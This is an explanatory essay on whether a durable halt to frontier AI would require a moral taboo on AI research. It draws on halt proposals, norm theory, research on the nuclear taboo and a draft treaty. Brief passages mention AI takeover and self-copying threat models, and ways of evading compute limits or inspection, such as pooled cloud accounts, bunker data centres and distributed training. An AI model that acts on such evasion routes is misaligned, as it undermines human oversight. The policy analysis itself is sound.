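# Would a lasting halt to frontier AI need a taboo on AI research?

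## Proposals to halt frontier AI, and the claim that a taboo is needed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Frontier development means designing and training systems more capable than any that exist. Since 2023, a number of scientists, campaigners and legislators have asked for that work to stop. Some of them want a pause, which is a short stop. Others want a halt, or shutdown, which is a stop everywhere with no fixed end date. A few of those who want a halt argue that laws and treaties would not keep it in place for long unless people also came to see building advanced AI as wrong in itself, much as they now see human cloning. Such a shared feeling is a taboo if it is strong enough that most people refuse to weigh the benefits of the act and shun anyone who commits it.

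### How a frontier model is made

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers run a training program that gradually adjusts these numbers, using an enormous body of text, images and practice tasks, to make good outputs more likely. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. For well over a decade, models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable.

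The operations run on specialised chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that in mid-2025 an H100, one of the most common AI chips from the American company Nvidia, cost about $30,000 and drew roughly as much power as an average American home. The largest data centres held hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and training a leading model used such chips for months. Very few firms can make these chips. TSMC in Taiwan does most of the fabrication, and the high-end work depends on a lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than ten years to copy that supply chain.

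The other ingredients are methods and the people who invent them. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same capability with less training compute. For example, a mixture-of-experts design passes each word through only part of the network, so the model can grow without the computation for each word growing with it. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates, based on the staff of the top companies, that hundreds or low thousands of people have the skills to make such advances, but says the true figure could be much higher. Their work is called capabilities research, as distinct from research on making AI systems safe.

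Governments can control AI hardware much more easily than training methods. Inspectors can count chips, trace power lines and walk into buildings, whereas someone can send an idea for a better training method by email. Better methods can also reduce the number of chips needed, and much of the argument about taboos starts from this. If a new technique cut the chips needed for a leading model from 100,000 to 10,000, the facility would no longer need as much power as a small city. It might fit inside Cheyenne Mountain, the American military bunker, whose diesel generators could probably run about 10,000 advanced chips. By the supplement's rough estimate, this would take a tanker of fuel every day, which an observer might well notice.

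### The calls to stop

Advocates of a halt worry mainly about losing control of AI. Developers train a model rather than write it line by line, so they cannot simply read off what it will try to do. They have to test it, and tests miss things. Advocates argue that with superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, people might get no chance to correct a mistake, and that it could kill everyone. Some people building AI have said things nearly as alarming. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI laboratory Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

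In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, made the first big public appeal for a pause. In an open letter, it asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

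Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for some twenty years, thought a six-month pause was far too short. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 essay for *TIME*, he wrote that the moratorium on large new training runs had to be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He argued that China would have to see that the United States was trying to prevent a lethal technology, not gain an advantage. The essay brought the idea of a shutdown, as distinct from a pause, into wide public debate.

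By October 2025 the Future of Life Institute had also dropped the six-month limit. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The preamble lists a wider set of fears than Yudkowsky's: people losing their economic usefulness, civil liberties and control over events, threats to national security, and possible extinction. Over 50,000 people had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right. The count later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, cites the organisers'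 polling, in which 64% agreed with the position and 5% supported the status quo. An advocate's poll deserves some scepticism, but wording alone probably does not explain such a wide gap.

The Statement's signatories ask for a ban that ends once certain conditions hold. This sets the proposal apart from a taboo, because people who think an act is wrong in itself do not usually specify conditions under which they would allow it.

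On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill in Britain, which would outlaw developing, deploying or operating such systems. Three days later ControlAI, a campaign group, published a letter supporting the bill from more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers. The signatories also asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Later that month, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, urged governments generally to act without waiting for another warning shot.

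*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a more detailed American proposal, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety group and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the present course. People could hold this view and keep their jobs, apparently without much awkwardness,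 which suggests that the field was far from a taboo in 2026.

### December 2026: a slowdown in words, no halt

No country has halted frontier development. The nearest thing so far is an agreement in principle among competitors to go slower. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that the companies should pace their work, and Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed it within nine hours. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei's plan. Outside evaluators would get offices, badges and laptops inside the laboratories. Governments would agree first to ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, then perhaps to test models before release. The hardest step would be a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves.

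All of this assumes that frontier development continues. Amodei also limited how much it could slow, writing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than their companies' lead over China's. In November he followed up with principles for legislation, which met a "chilly reception" outside his own company, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Some critics want much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that safety experts warned his law would still allow dangerous progress. President Trump had already told the United Nations in September that the United States rejects global oversight of AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

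In 2025, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* described algorithmic progress as a product of human skill and effort. It warned that control would become especially difficult once AI automated parts of the work, because anyone can copy software. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. This could weaken a taboo, which works through researchers' consciences and reputations, because a project would have to recruit fewer people willing to break it.

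### Where the claim about a taboo comes from

Greg Colbourn, an advocate of a global stop, made the claim explicitly in a 2023 discussion on the EA Forum, the main website of the effective altruism movement. He wrote that a moratorium on training new language models could help, but that the research also had to become morally unacceptable, because people could easily get around any limit on compute. For instance, they might open many false accounts with cloud providers and combine the computing power. Colbourn thought this sort of rule-bending was typical of activities that are regulated but not taboo. He contrasted these with human cloning and genetic enhancement, where he thought the taboo was the main reason nobody was doing the work, even underground.

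Another forum member objected that frontier training runs are so large and expensive that only the richest organisations could attempt one, so a regulator would know whom to watch. Colbourn replied that enthusiasts could raise the money by crowdfunding, as cryptocurrency projects had, and that the runs would keep getting cheaper. Colbourn wrote that "a taboo is far stronger than regulation." The crowdfunding forecast has not come true at the frontier, where very large companies still produce the leading models of 2026. The point about falling costs is more serious, and it does not depend on who pays.

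In a longer post that autumn, Colbourn made a milder version of the argument. On whether an indefinite moratorium would require a global police state, Colbourn answered that a taboo "can go a long way to reducing the need for enforcement". Reproductive cloning was again the example, since there is no black market in it for the police to shut down. Colbourn also cited the control of enriched uranium, but that precedent weakens the case for a taboo, because the world restrains the spread of nuclear weapons largely through monitoring and inspection. If graphics chips are like uranium, as Colbourn suggested, a moratorium might depend mostly on law and inspectors.

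Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In an essay for a forecasting contest in May 2023, he argued that a moral backlash could slow AI more than even very strict global regulation, because it would drive away the talent, money and suppliers that the work depends on. This was a prediction, and Miller expressly took no position on whether such a backlash would be good. He was also concerned with slowing AI over the next two decades, which would be easier for a taboo to achieve than a complete halt lasting longer than that.

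Colbourn worried that people would evade the rules, while Miller doubted that governments would adopt them at all. Miller argued that stigma, the loss of standing that people suffer for what they do, usually comes before the law. Revulsion at gas in the First World War made it fairly easy to ban chemical weapons, and bans on human cloning followed the moral reaction of the 1990s. Miller thought worldwide regulation of AI was probably impossible without worldwide stigma. A taboo might therefore be necessary to start a halt or to sustain one, and evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the other.

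People give roughly three answers to whether a lasting halt would need a taboo. The first, the strong form of Colbourn's view, is that a taboo is necessary because determined people will eventually get around any rule they do not feel bound by.

The second view is that a taboo would be useful but something else could take its place. Yudkowsky and Soares strongly want a halt, but their supplement says only that "Social taboos would help, too". They mention the Asilomar conference of 1975, after which biologists voluntarily held off from certain experiments on recombinant DNA, and they would like AI researchers who carry on to lose their funding and be shunned by their peers. But they rely mainly on legal restrictions, which they consider extremely likely to be necessary unless the culture of the field changes dramatically and soon. They also rely heavily on heads of government understanding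 that they and their families would otherwise die. A leader could act on that motive of self-preservation without finding AI research shameful.

The third answer is that a taboo is unattainable or would do harm. Critics have mostly argued against bans and slowdowns, so the case against a taboo has to draw on those arguments. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argues that restraint lets less scrupulous rivals catch up, and a taboo that took hold in California but not in China would have the same problem. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), expects AI to bring great benefits for medicine and the relief of poverty, and maintains that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI as well as on whether they do. A taboo leaves little room to distinguish between ways of building it. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize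 today’s AI* (2026), objects that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the American bill would forbid. A taboo that was too broad would be harder to correct than a law, because nobody has the authority to amend it.

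## What "taboo", "durable" and "necessary" mean

A taboo exists only in what people believe about an act and what they think everyone else believes about it, so taboos are hard to recognise. If nobody in a country builds some machine, the country may have a taboo on it, a well-enforced law against it, or no use for it.

### From social norms to taboos

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri treats a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow only if they have certain expectations about other people, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild*, a review of one of her books. Empirical expectations concern what other people do, and normative expectations concern what other people think one ought to do. A group has a social norm if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough others follow it and expect them to do the same.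 They need not like the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the related idea that such expectations are self-fulfilling. People conform because they expect others to, which gives others a reason to expect conformity too.

A norm can make restraint possible without making it secure, as an example with invented scores shows. Two AI laboratories each choose whether to hold back or race. Each scores 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Racing scores higher whatever the other laboratory does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had held back. Now suppose that, under a norm, a laboratory loses 2 points of standing if it races while the other holds back. Racing alone then scores 2, which is less than the 3 for holding back together, so each laboratory does best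 to hold back if it expects the other to. If it expects the other to race, it still does best to race, because 1 is better than 0.

A taboo ought to be sturdier than that, because people who think an act is wrong in itself will refuse to do it even when others go ahead. Their refusal is unconditional, so it is a moral conviction rather than a norm in Bicchieri's sense. Real taboos probably mix the two, with some people refusing whatever happens and others complying because the first group would otherwise shun them. The proportions matter a good deal when somebody breaks the taboo and goes unpunished.

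The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied this refusal. Econlib's *Tetlock the Prophet* quotes a definition of a sacred value as one with "infinite or transcendental significance that precludes comparisons" with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off exchanges a sacred value for an ordinary good such as money. In two of the five studies in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), people responded with moral outrage to proposals to put a price on sacred values. They also tried to restore their own sense of decency, which the researchers called moral cleansing, apparently because merely considering the trade made them feel tainted.

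*Tetlock and Taboo*, a summary of this research, describes a way to test how deep such a refusal goes, using markets for organs and for adoption, which about 90% of the people surveyed opposed. Researchers can ask opponents for their reasons and then change the scenario to see whether they feel plain aversion or are relying on beliefs about consequences. Someone who opposes organ markets only because the poor would suffer is relying on a prediction, which new facts could change. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, also found that people often accept a trade-off that outraged them once somebody redescribes it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. Opponents of an AI taboo could readily argue that the trade-off is tragic by pointing to the people who will die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

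In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald describes a taboo as an especially forceful prohibition that protects people from behaviour they regard as dangerous. It draws a bright line, and people expect awful or unpredictable consequences if anyone crosses it. Tannenwald also insists that the taboo is the belief about the behaviour, not the behaviour itself, so a long period without the behaviour is not enough to establish that a taboo exists.

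Together, these accounts imply that people under a taboo refuse to weigh the benefits of an act, and that they expect others to refuse too and to shun anyone who doesn't.

### Would people refuse if it were legal, safe and profitable?

People may refuse to do something for reasons other than a taboo. To tell the difference, one can ask whether they would still refuse if the act were legal, if they could safely get away with it, and if it were profitable.

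People who hold back only because of a law would stop holding back if the law were repealed. Matthijs Maas gives an example of restraint based on law in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). For centuries nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. There was presumably nothing shameful about sawing wood by machine, and an inventor who learned that it was legal could have gone ahead. The restraint still lasted for centuries, so restraint weaker than a taboo can be durable.

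Stigma is harder to separate from a taboo, because it is one way people enforce taboos. But someone who refuses to do the work only for fear of losing friends and funding would do it in secret. If most people in a field were privately willing but afraid of each other, the norm would have very little conviction behind it and might collapse quickly once a few respected people admitted what they thought.

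Professional self-restraint is usually conditional. The biologists who held off from recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s wanted time to work out precautions, and they never regarded the experiments as wrong in themselves. Prudence is also conditional, but on consequences. "Profitable" here has to mean that a person expects to come out ahead overall, so someone who expects a project to kill them does not expect to profit from it. A head of government who forbids superintelligence for fear of dying would go on forbidding it even if every law against it were repealed, but this is prudence rather than a taboo, because the objection would disappear if new evidence convinced that leader the project was safe.

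This is awkward for advocates of a halt, who want one mainly because they predict bad consequences without it. For that prediction to become a taboo, people would have to stop reassessing it.

### The nuclear and chemical weapons taboos

Most research on taboos against technologies is about weapons. In 1955 President Eisenhower told a press conference that the United States should treat nuclear weapons no differently from bullets. The next year Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the whole world would come to accept their use. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

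Deterrence, or fear of retaliation, is the usual explanation for why states have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) points to cases it does not cover. For roughly the first ten years, the United States had a nuclear monopoly and then an overwhelming advantage. It later fought in Vietnam and Iraq without using nuclear weapons, as Britain did in the Falklands and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and none of these opponents could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The 1991 Gulf War comes closest to a real-life version of the test. A small nuclear weapon would have been militarily useful against Iraqi troops in the desert and need not have killed many civilians, but American leaders did not use one.

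CNDP's *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?* describes a scholarly disagreement over why countries refrain from using nuclear weapons. Some scholars think countries have only kept up a tradition of non-use, because leaders worry about the precedent they would set by breaking it. A single violation would, by definition, end such a tradition. Others see a real moral inhibition. The Gulf War fits both views, since a leader worried about precedent would also have decided against using a small nuclear weapon.

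Tannenwald's evidence for an inhibition is largely how people talked. American leaders were already using the word "taboo" in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any tradition of non-use to describe, and some of them resented the constraint. Tannenwald does not say the taboo explains everything, and grants that luck played a part.

The nuclear taboo covers only the use of nuclear weapons, and no treaty that binds the nuclear powers bans that use outright. In 1996 the World Court declined to rule that use would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. States owned nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons at the height of the arms race in the 1980s, and governments planned openly for firing them. A taboo on frontier AI would have to cover building it, and the nuclear taboo never covered building weapons in countries that already had them.

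International law does ban the use of chemical weapons. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argued that neither their cruelty nor their limited military value was enough to explain why people singled them out. Aversion to them does seem to depend on more than the number of deaths they cause. When researchers asked 2,350 people in the United States and Britain about strikes in an imagined war with North Korea, the respondents correctly judged nuclear weapons to be more destructive and less able to spare civilians, but they were more averse to using chemical ones. The legal ban may account for some of that difference.

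### The *Atomic Aversion* experiments

If ordinary people had a nuclear taboo, an increase in the military benefits of a nuclear strike should hardly make them more willing to support one. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested this in *Atomic Aversion* by surveying Americans. Respondents read a mock news story in which al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria that the United States could destroy with either conventional or nuclear missiles. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on which version of the story the respondent read. Both strikes were expected to kill the same number of civilians.

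About 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike to the conventional one when both were equally likely to work, and about half did when the conventional strike was only half as likely to work. Press and colleagues concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, with few of the features of a taboo. Many opponents said they feared setting a precedent that might later lead someone to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This objection depends on consequences, so it could change with circumstances.

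In a later experiment, Sagan and Valentino described a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would spare about 20,000 American soldiers. Just over 59% said they would support a president who ordered the strike, whether it killed 100,000 Iranian civilians or two million, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) extended the research from the United States to Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons and the British the least. In all four countries, a majority or nearly a majority would support nuclear use if it worked better than the alternatives, and support fell as civilian deaths rose. Survey experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, found that between 37% and 54% supported a nuclear strike even when a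 foreign country carried it out. None of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons, which probably made the strikes easier to approve.

Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, went back to the Iran story with 2,957 American adults and varied the forecast of American deaths from 100 to 40,000, with one version giving no number. People who opposed nuclear weapons grew more accepting as the forecast rose. But their weighing was not very consistent. Respondents were less willing to support a strike that cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than one that cut them from 8,000 to none, although both would save 8,000 lives. So "calculation" slightly overstates what these respondents did, but they were certainly making comparisons, which people with a taboo refuse to do.

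The same researchers warn that people appalled by a strike that kills thousands may come to accept it as a lesser evil when the alternative would kill millions. This could easily happen with AI. A government that would never otherwise start a forbidden project might start a small, careful one if it believed a rival had a large, reckless one.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that these experiments use invented scenarios without real political stakes. They ran their own during the 2016 American presidential campaign, using Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons, to study what happens when a real candidate challenges the norms in a highly polarised election.

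The other objection is that the public does not launch missiles. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran parallel surveys and found American military officers and strategists significantly more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, also report substantial gaps. This is a good objection, but it only partly defends the taboo. Logan found that members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons, or cared more about the issue, behaved more like the elite. The elite may therefore be reluctant because they understand the consequences better, which would be prudence rather than a taboo. Public opinion can also influence elites. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) report that British parliamentarians and American and British officials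 became notably more willing to endorse first use against a country without nuclear weapons when told that the public strongly supported a nuclear strike. Bicchieri's theory predicts something like this, since the officials had learned that fewer people would disapprove.

For AI, the relevant elite is the few hundred or few thousand people who can advance the methods, together with the executives and officials who fund and direct them. Polls showing that most of the public wants to prohibit superintelligence don't measure what this group feels, or whether the public would change its mind if offered enough in return. An AI version of *Atomic Aversion* could vary the benefit on offer, from a slightly better office assistant to a cure for most cancers, while holding the danger fixed. If opposition barely changed, something close to a taboo would exist, but if it fell steadily as the benefit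 grew, the polls would have measured an opinion about risks and benefits.

### How long is durable?

A durable halt holds for decades, through changes of government and falls in the cost of breaking it. The number of decades matters a lot because the risk of failure accumulates. If a halt has a fixed 1% chance each year of failing for good, its chance of lasting 20 years is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%.

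| Yearly chance of failure | Survives 5 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |

A system of treaties and inspectors that fails on average once in twenty years would work fairly well for a five-year pause but would be almost useless for a century-long one. The table also probably overstates the chance that a long halt would last, because the yearly risk of failure would probably rise as chips and methods improved. But the risk could fall if a taboo took hold and strengthened over time.

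A halt may not need to last a century. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a ban should eventually end, because they want humanity's descendants to be free to become what they wish. If a halt only has to last until people can build superintelligence safely, nobody knows how long it must be, because that depends on how fast research on how to do that goes.

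### Four readings of "necessary"

The claim that a halt needs a taboo could mean at least four different things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

On the strict reading, no halt could last without a taboo, however good the laws and inspections. This is a claim about what is possible, so a single counterexample would refute it. The ideal one would be a halt to frontier AI that lasted for decades among people who felt no revulsion at the work. No such case can exist yet, so the evidence has to come from other technologies that were tempting and became cheaper but still stayed out of use under law alone. Defenders of the strict reading can always reply that AI is more tempting than any of these, and sometimes they will be right, so they should say in advance which cases would count as counterexamples.

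The more modest surveillance reading is that a state could enforce a halt without a taboo, but only by watching people so closely that few would want to live there. Colbourn's remark that a taboo would reduce the need for enforcement suggests this reading. So does Yudkowsky and Soares's guess, in the same discussion of monitoring, that holding AI forever at about its present level would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". A counterexample would be a long-lasting restriction on research that needed neither a taboo nor intrusive surveillance. "Intrusive" has to be defined beforehand, because otherwise any enforcement that worked could be called intrusive afterwards. A reasonable definition would exclude inspecting chip factories and data centres, which is ordinary industrial regulation, but include monitoring what individuals read, write and run on their own computers.

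Others might mean only that a taboo would greatly improve the odds. That is not strictly necessity, but people often say "we need" when they mean "we would be much better off with". One counterexample cannot refute this weaker claim. It would be undermined if restrictions backed by a taboo lasted no longer than restrictions without one, where temptation and enforcement were similar. Both meanings also appear in the literature on nuclear weapons. Tannenwald calls the taboo "a necessary element" in explaining the non-use of nuclear weapons, then says more cautiously that it made their use less likely, which is much easier to support.

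Finally, a taboo might come with any lasting halt without helping to cause it, just as everyone who reaches 100 has wrinkles but wrinkles do not prolong life. If governments kept frontier AI illegal for fifty years, a generation would grow up without ever meeting anyone who worked on it, and might well find the idea repellent. Every lasting halt would then come with a taboo, but campaigners would gain nothing by trying to create the taboo first, because the law would have caused the halt.

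The by-product reading is hard to tell apart from the strict one, because on both, every lasting halt comes with a taboo. It helps to look at when the taboo appears and what happens when the law ends. If people keep refusing after a law lapses, or refuse in places that never had one, the taboo has some force of its own. If a ban lasts for several generations and the people under it are still willing to break it, taboos do not reliably arise even as by-products. The nuclear case counts somewhat against a pure by-product reading. Tannenwald dates the first signs of the taboo to before the superpowers' stalemate of the 1960s, and argues that it grew under pressure from campaigners and countries without the bomb, despite steady resistance from the American government.

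Which of these readings is worth arguing about depends on how long the halt lasts. Over five years the strict reading is hard to believe, because even a capable country would need longer than that to copy the advanced chip supply chain, and a new taboo would have little time to form. A 20-year halt is the real test, because methods could improve a great deal, several elections would pass, and most of the treaty's negotiators would have left office, yet many researchers with the old skills would still be working. At 100 years, everyone involved would have been born under the ban. It is hard to imagine them keeping it without a strong shared feeling that they should, but by then it would also be very hard to tell whether that feeling sustained the ban or resulted from it.

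### The argument in five premises

The case for the strict reading combines claims that different advocates of a halt have made separately:

1. Limits on hardware weaken as algorithms improve.
2. A durable halt therefore has to stop the research itself, and not only the large training runs.
3. Law and inspection alone cannot stop that research.
4. A taboo can.
5. Nothing else can.

The conclusion is that no durable halt is possible without a taboo.

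The first premise depends on how fast methods improve, as well as on whether they improve. If they improve slowly, or if regulators can lower the permitted number of chips as quickly as methods improve, hardware limits could hold for many years and the argument would apply only to very long halts. The second premise also has support that does not depend on the first. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that preventing superintelligence for decades "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely", because nobody knows where the critical thresholds lie.

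The third premise depends heavily on the word "alone". In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Scher (2025) proposes a treaty that would ban large training runs and restrict research, with an international body to monitor compliance. Scher admits that inspectors would struggle to distinguish harmless AI work from dangerous work, but proposing the treaty suggests a belief that law could still succeed. To support the strict reading, an advocate has to show that this difficulty would make the law fail, not just make it harder to enforce.

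Colbourn's example of human cloning bears on the fourth premise. The conclusion does not depend on this premise, because if research must stop and only a taboo could stop it, then a taboo is necessary whether or not it would succeed. Without the premise, though, the same reasoning would equally support the view that a durable halt is impossible, and the advocate would have no reason to recommend a taboo. The premise can also be true in a weaker form, in which a taboo stops nearly all researchers and the police deal with the rest.

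The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which is also the hardest to establish because it rules out every alternative, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Colbourn's claim that a taboo is far stronger than regulation does not establish it, since a weaker barrier might still be strong enough. The premise also doesn't allow for combinations, such as moderately good inspection together with leaders who are afraid of dying. An advocate can weaken the premise to "nothing else can without intrusive surveillance" (the surveillance reading) or "anything else would probably fail" (the odds reading). Both changes make the argument easier to defend, but they also make creating a taboo less urgent, since a government could then reasonably accept more surveillance or worse odds.

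## Which AI research a taboo would cover

If a durable halt has to stop research as well as large training runs, researchers need to know which work to refuse. A taboo on human cloning is fairly simple to define, because everyone knows what a cloned baby would be. AI research has no similarly clear dividing line, because researchers can use much the same code to find tumours in scans and to make a chatbot better at planning.

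A taboo depends on clear boundaries more than a law does. A court can hear expert witnesses for weeks before deciding whether someone broke a rule, but people who shun an offender usually have to go by what they can see. If half of a researcher's colleagues consider a paper shameful and the other half consider it harmless statistics, many will still associate with the author. Cautious researchers may also give up useful work because they can't predict what others will think of it.

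### Four possible targets

The broadest taboo would cover all AI research. Colleagues could recognise most breaches, since anyone who trains a neural network leaves code and data behind. But the taboo would apply to a vast number of people. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Most of them do nothing that could plausibly lead to superintelligence. A taboo that condemned hospital AI that detects tumours would have trouble keeping public support. The taboo would still miss neuroscientists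 who study how brains learn, although their findings might one day help someone build superintelligence.

Capabilities research on general systems is closer to what advocates of a halt fear. A taboo on it would cover much of the staff at the leading companies, including the small group who matter most. Scher and colleagues cite the head of an Amazon research lab, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. The taboo would not cover people who build specialised systems, and anyone who could pass off general work as specialised would also escape it. But people training the successor to a company's best model would know that it applied to them.

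In less central cases, even the person running an experiment may not know what it means. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that many ideas do well in small experiments and then fail in large ones, so a colleague watching the small experiment cannot tell a breakthrough from a dead end. There may also be little for a colleague to see, since about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide.

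Publishing a more efficient training method is much easier to recognise. A paper has named authors and a date, and its abstract usually states the saving. A taboo on such papers would affect university researchers and companies that release their methods, but companies that keep their methods secret could carry on improving their models. It might still slow the work. TsviBT (2024), in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, argues that researchers generally want to "think publishable thoughts" and to do something their society considers good or at least neutral, so even a ban that people could physically evade would have some effect. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across all kinds of intellectual work.) In the United States, a law against publishing such papers could be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government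 restriction. A taboo would have an advantage here, because the First Amendment doesn't stop scientists from condemning each other's papers. MIRI has published a paper on the litigation that AI rules could face, including First Amendment challenges.

A taboo only on building superintelligence would apply to almost nobody until it was too late, even though that is the easiest act to condemn and the closest parallel to cloning a baby. Each researcher could say that their own step was not the last, and nearly all of them would be right. Scher and colleagues do not know where the point of no return lies either, so their treaty also forbids activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence.

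### The objection to banning an outcome

A lawyer's post on the forum LessWrong, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, raises a similar problem with laws. Some campaigners want to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer objects that such a rule cannot apply until the harm has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. Nuclear agreements use quantities that inspectors can measure beforehand, such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile's capacity to carry 500 kg for 300 km. The lawyer wants similar thresholds for AI, perhaps based on dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help or systematically deceiving people. Anyone who crossed a threshold would be liable, whatever their intentions.

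The draft treaty is partly open to this objection. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test. But the same article presumes that anyone who breaks the treaty's training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors need to prove only that a training run broke the limits. The objection is stronger against a slogan, or against a bill that relied on such a definition alone.

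The lawyer's alternative is to limit what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would also prefer this, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer might not learn that a system can copy itself until after training it. Authorities can act earlier if they measure computation instead, but the lawyer considers compute caps a blunt proxy and expects company lawyers to find ways around them.

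TsviBT doubts that vague definitions would doom a ban, because courts already handle crimes, such as murder, that depend on what someone intended or believed. The lawyer replies that society survives a wrong verdict in a murder trial but might not survive if companies mostly got around a ban on AGI, as multinationals avoid tax while obeying the letter of the law. A taboo might help here, because people can despise a company that uses loopholes to stay within the law. But they would still have to agree on what the company had done wrong.

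### Article VIII of the draft treaty

MIRI's treaty tries to name the dangerous research in advance. Article VIII restricts research only if it would materially advance toward superintelligence or make it harder to verify that countries are complying. The restricted work includes:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities toward superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computation needed to get there;
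- ways of spreading training across many sites, outside monitored facilities, or of evading the treaty's limits on computation;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

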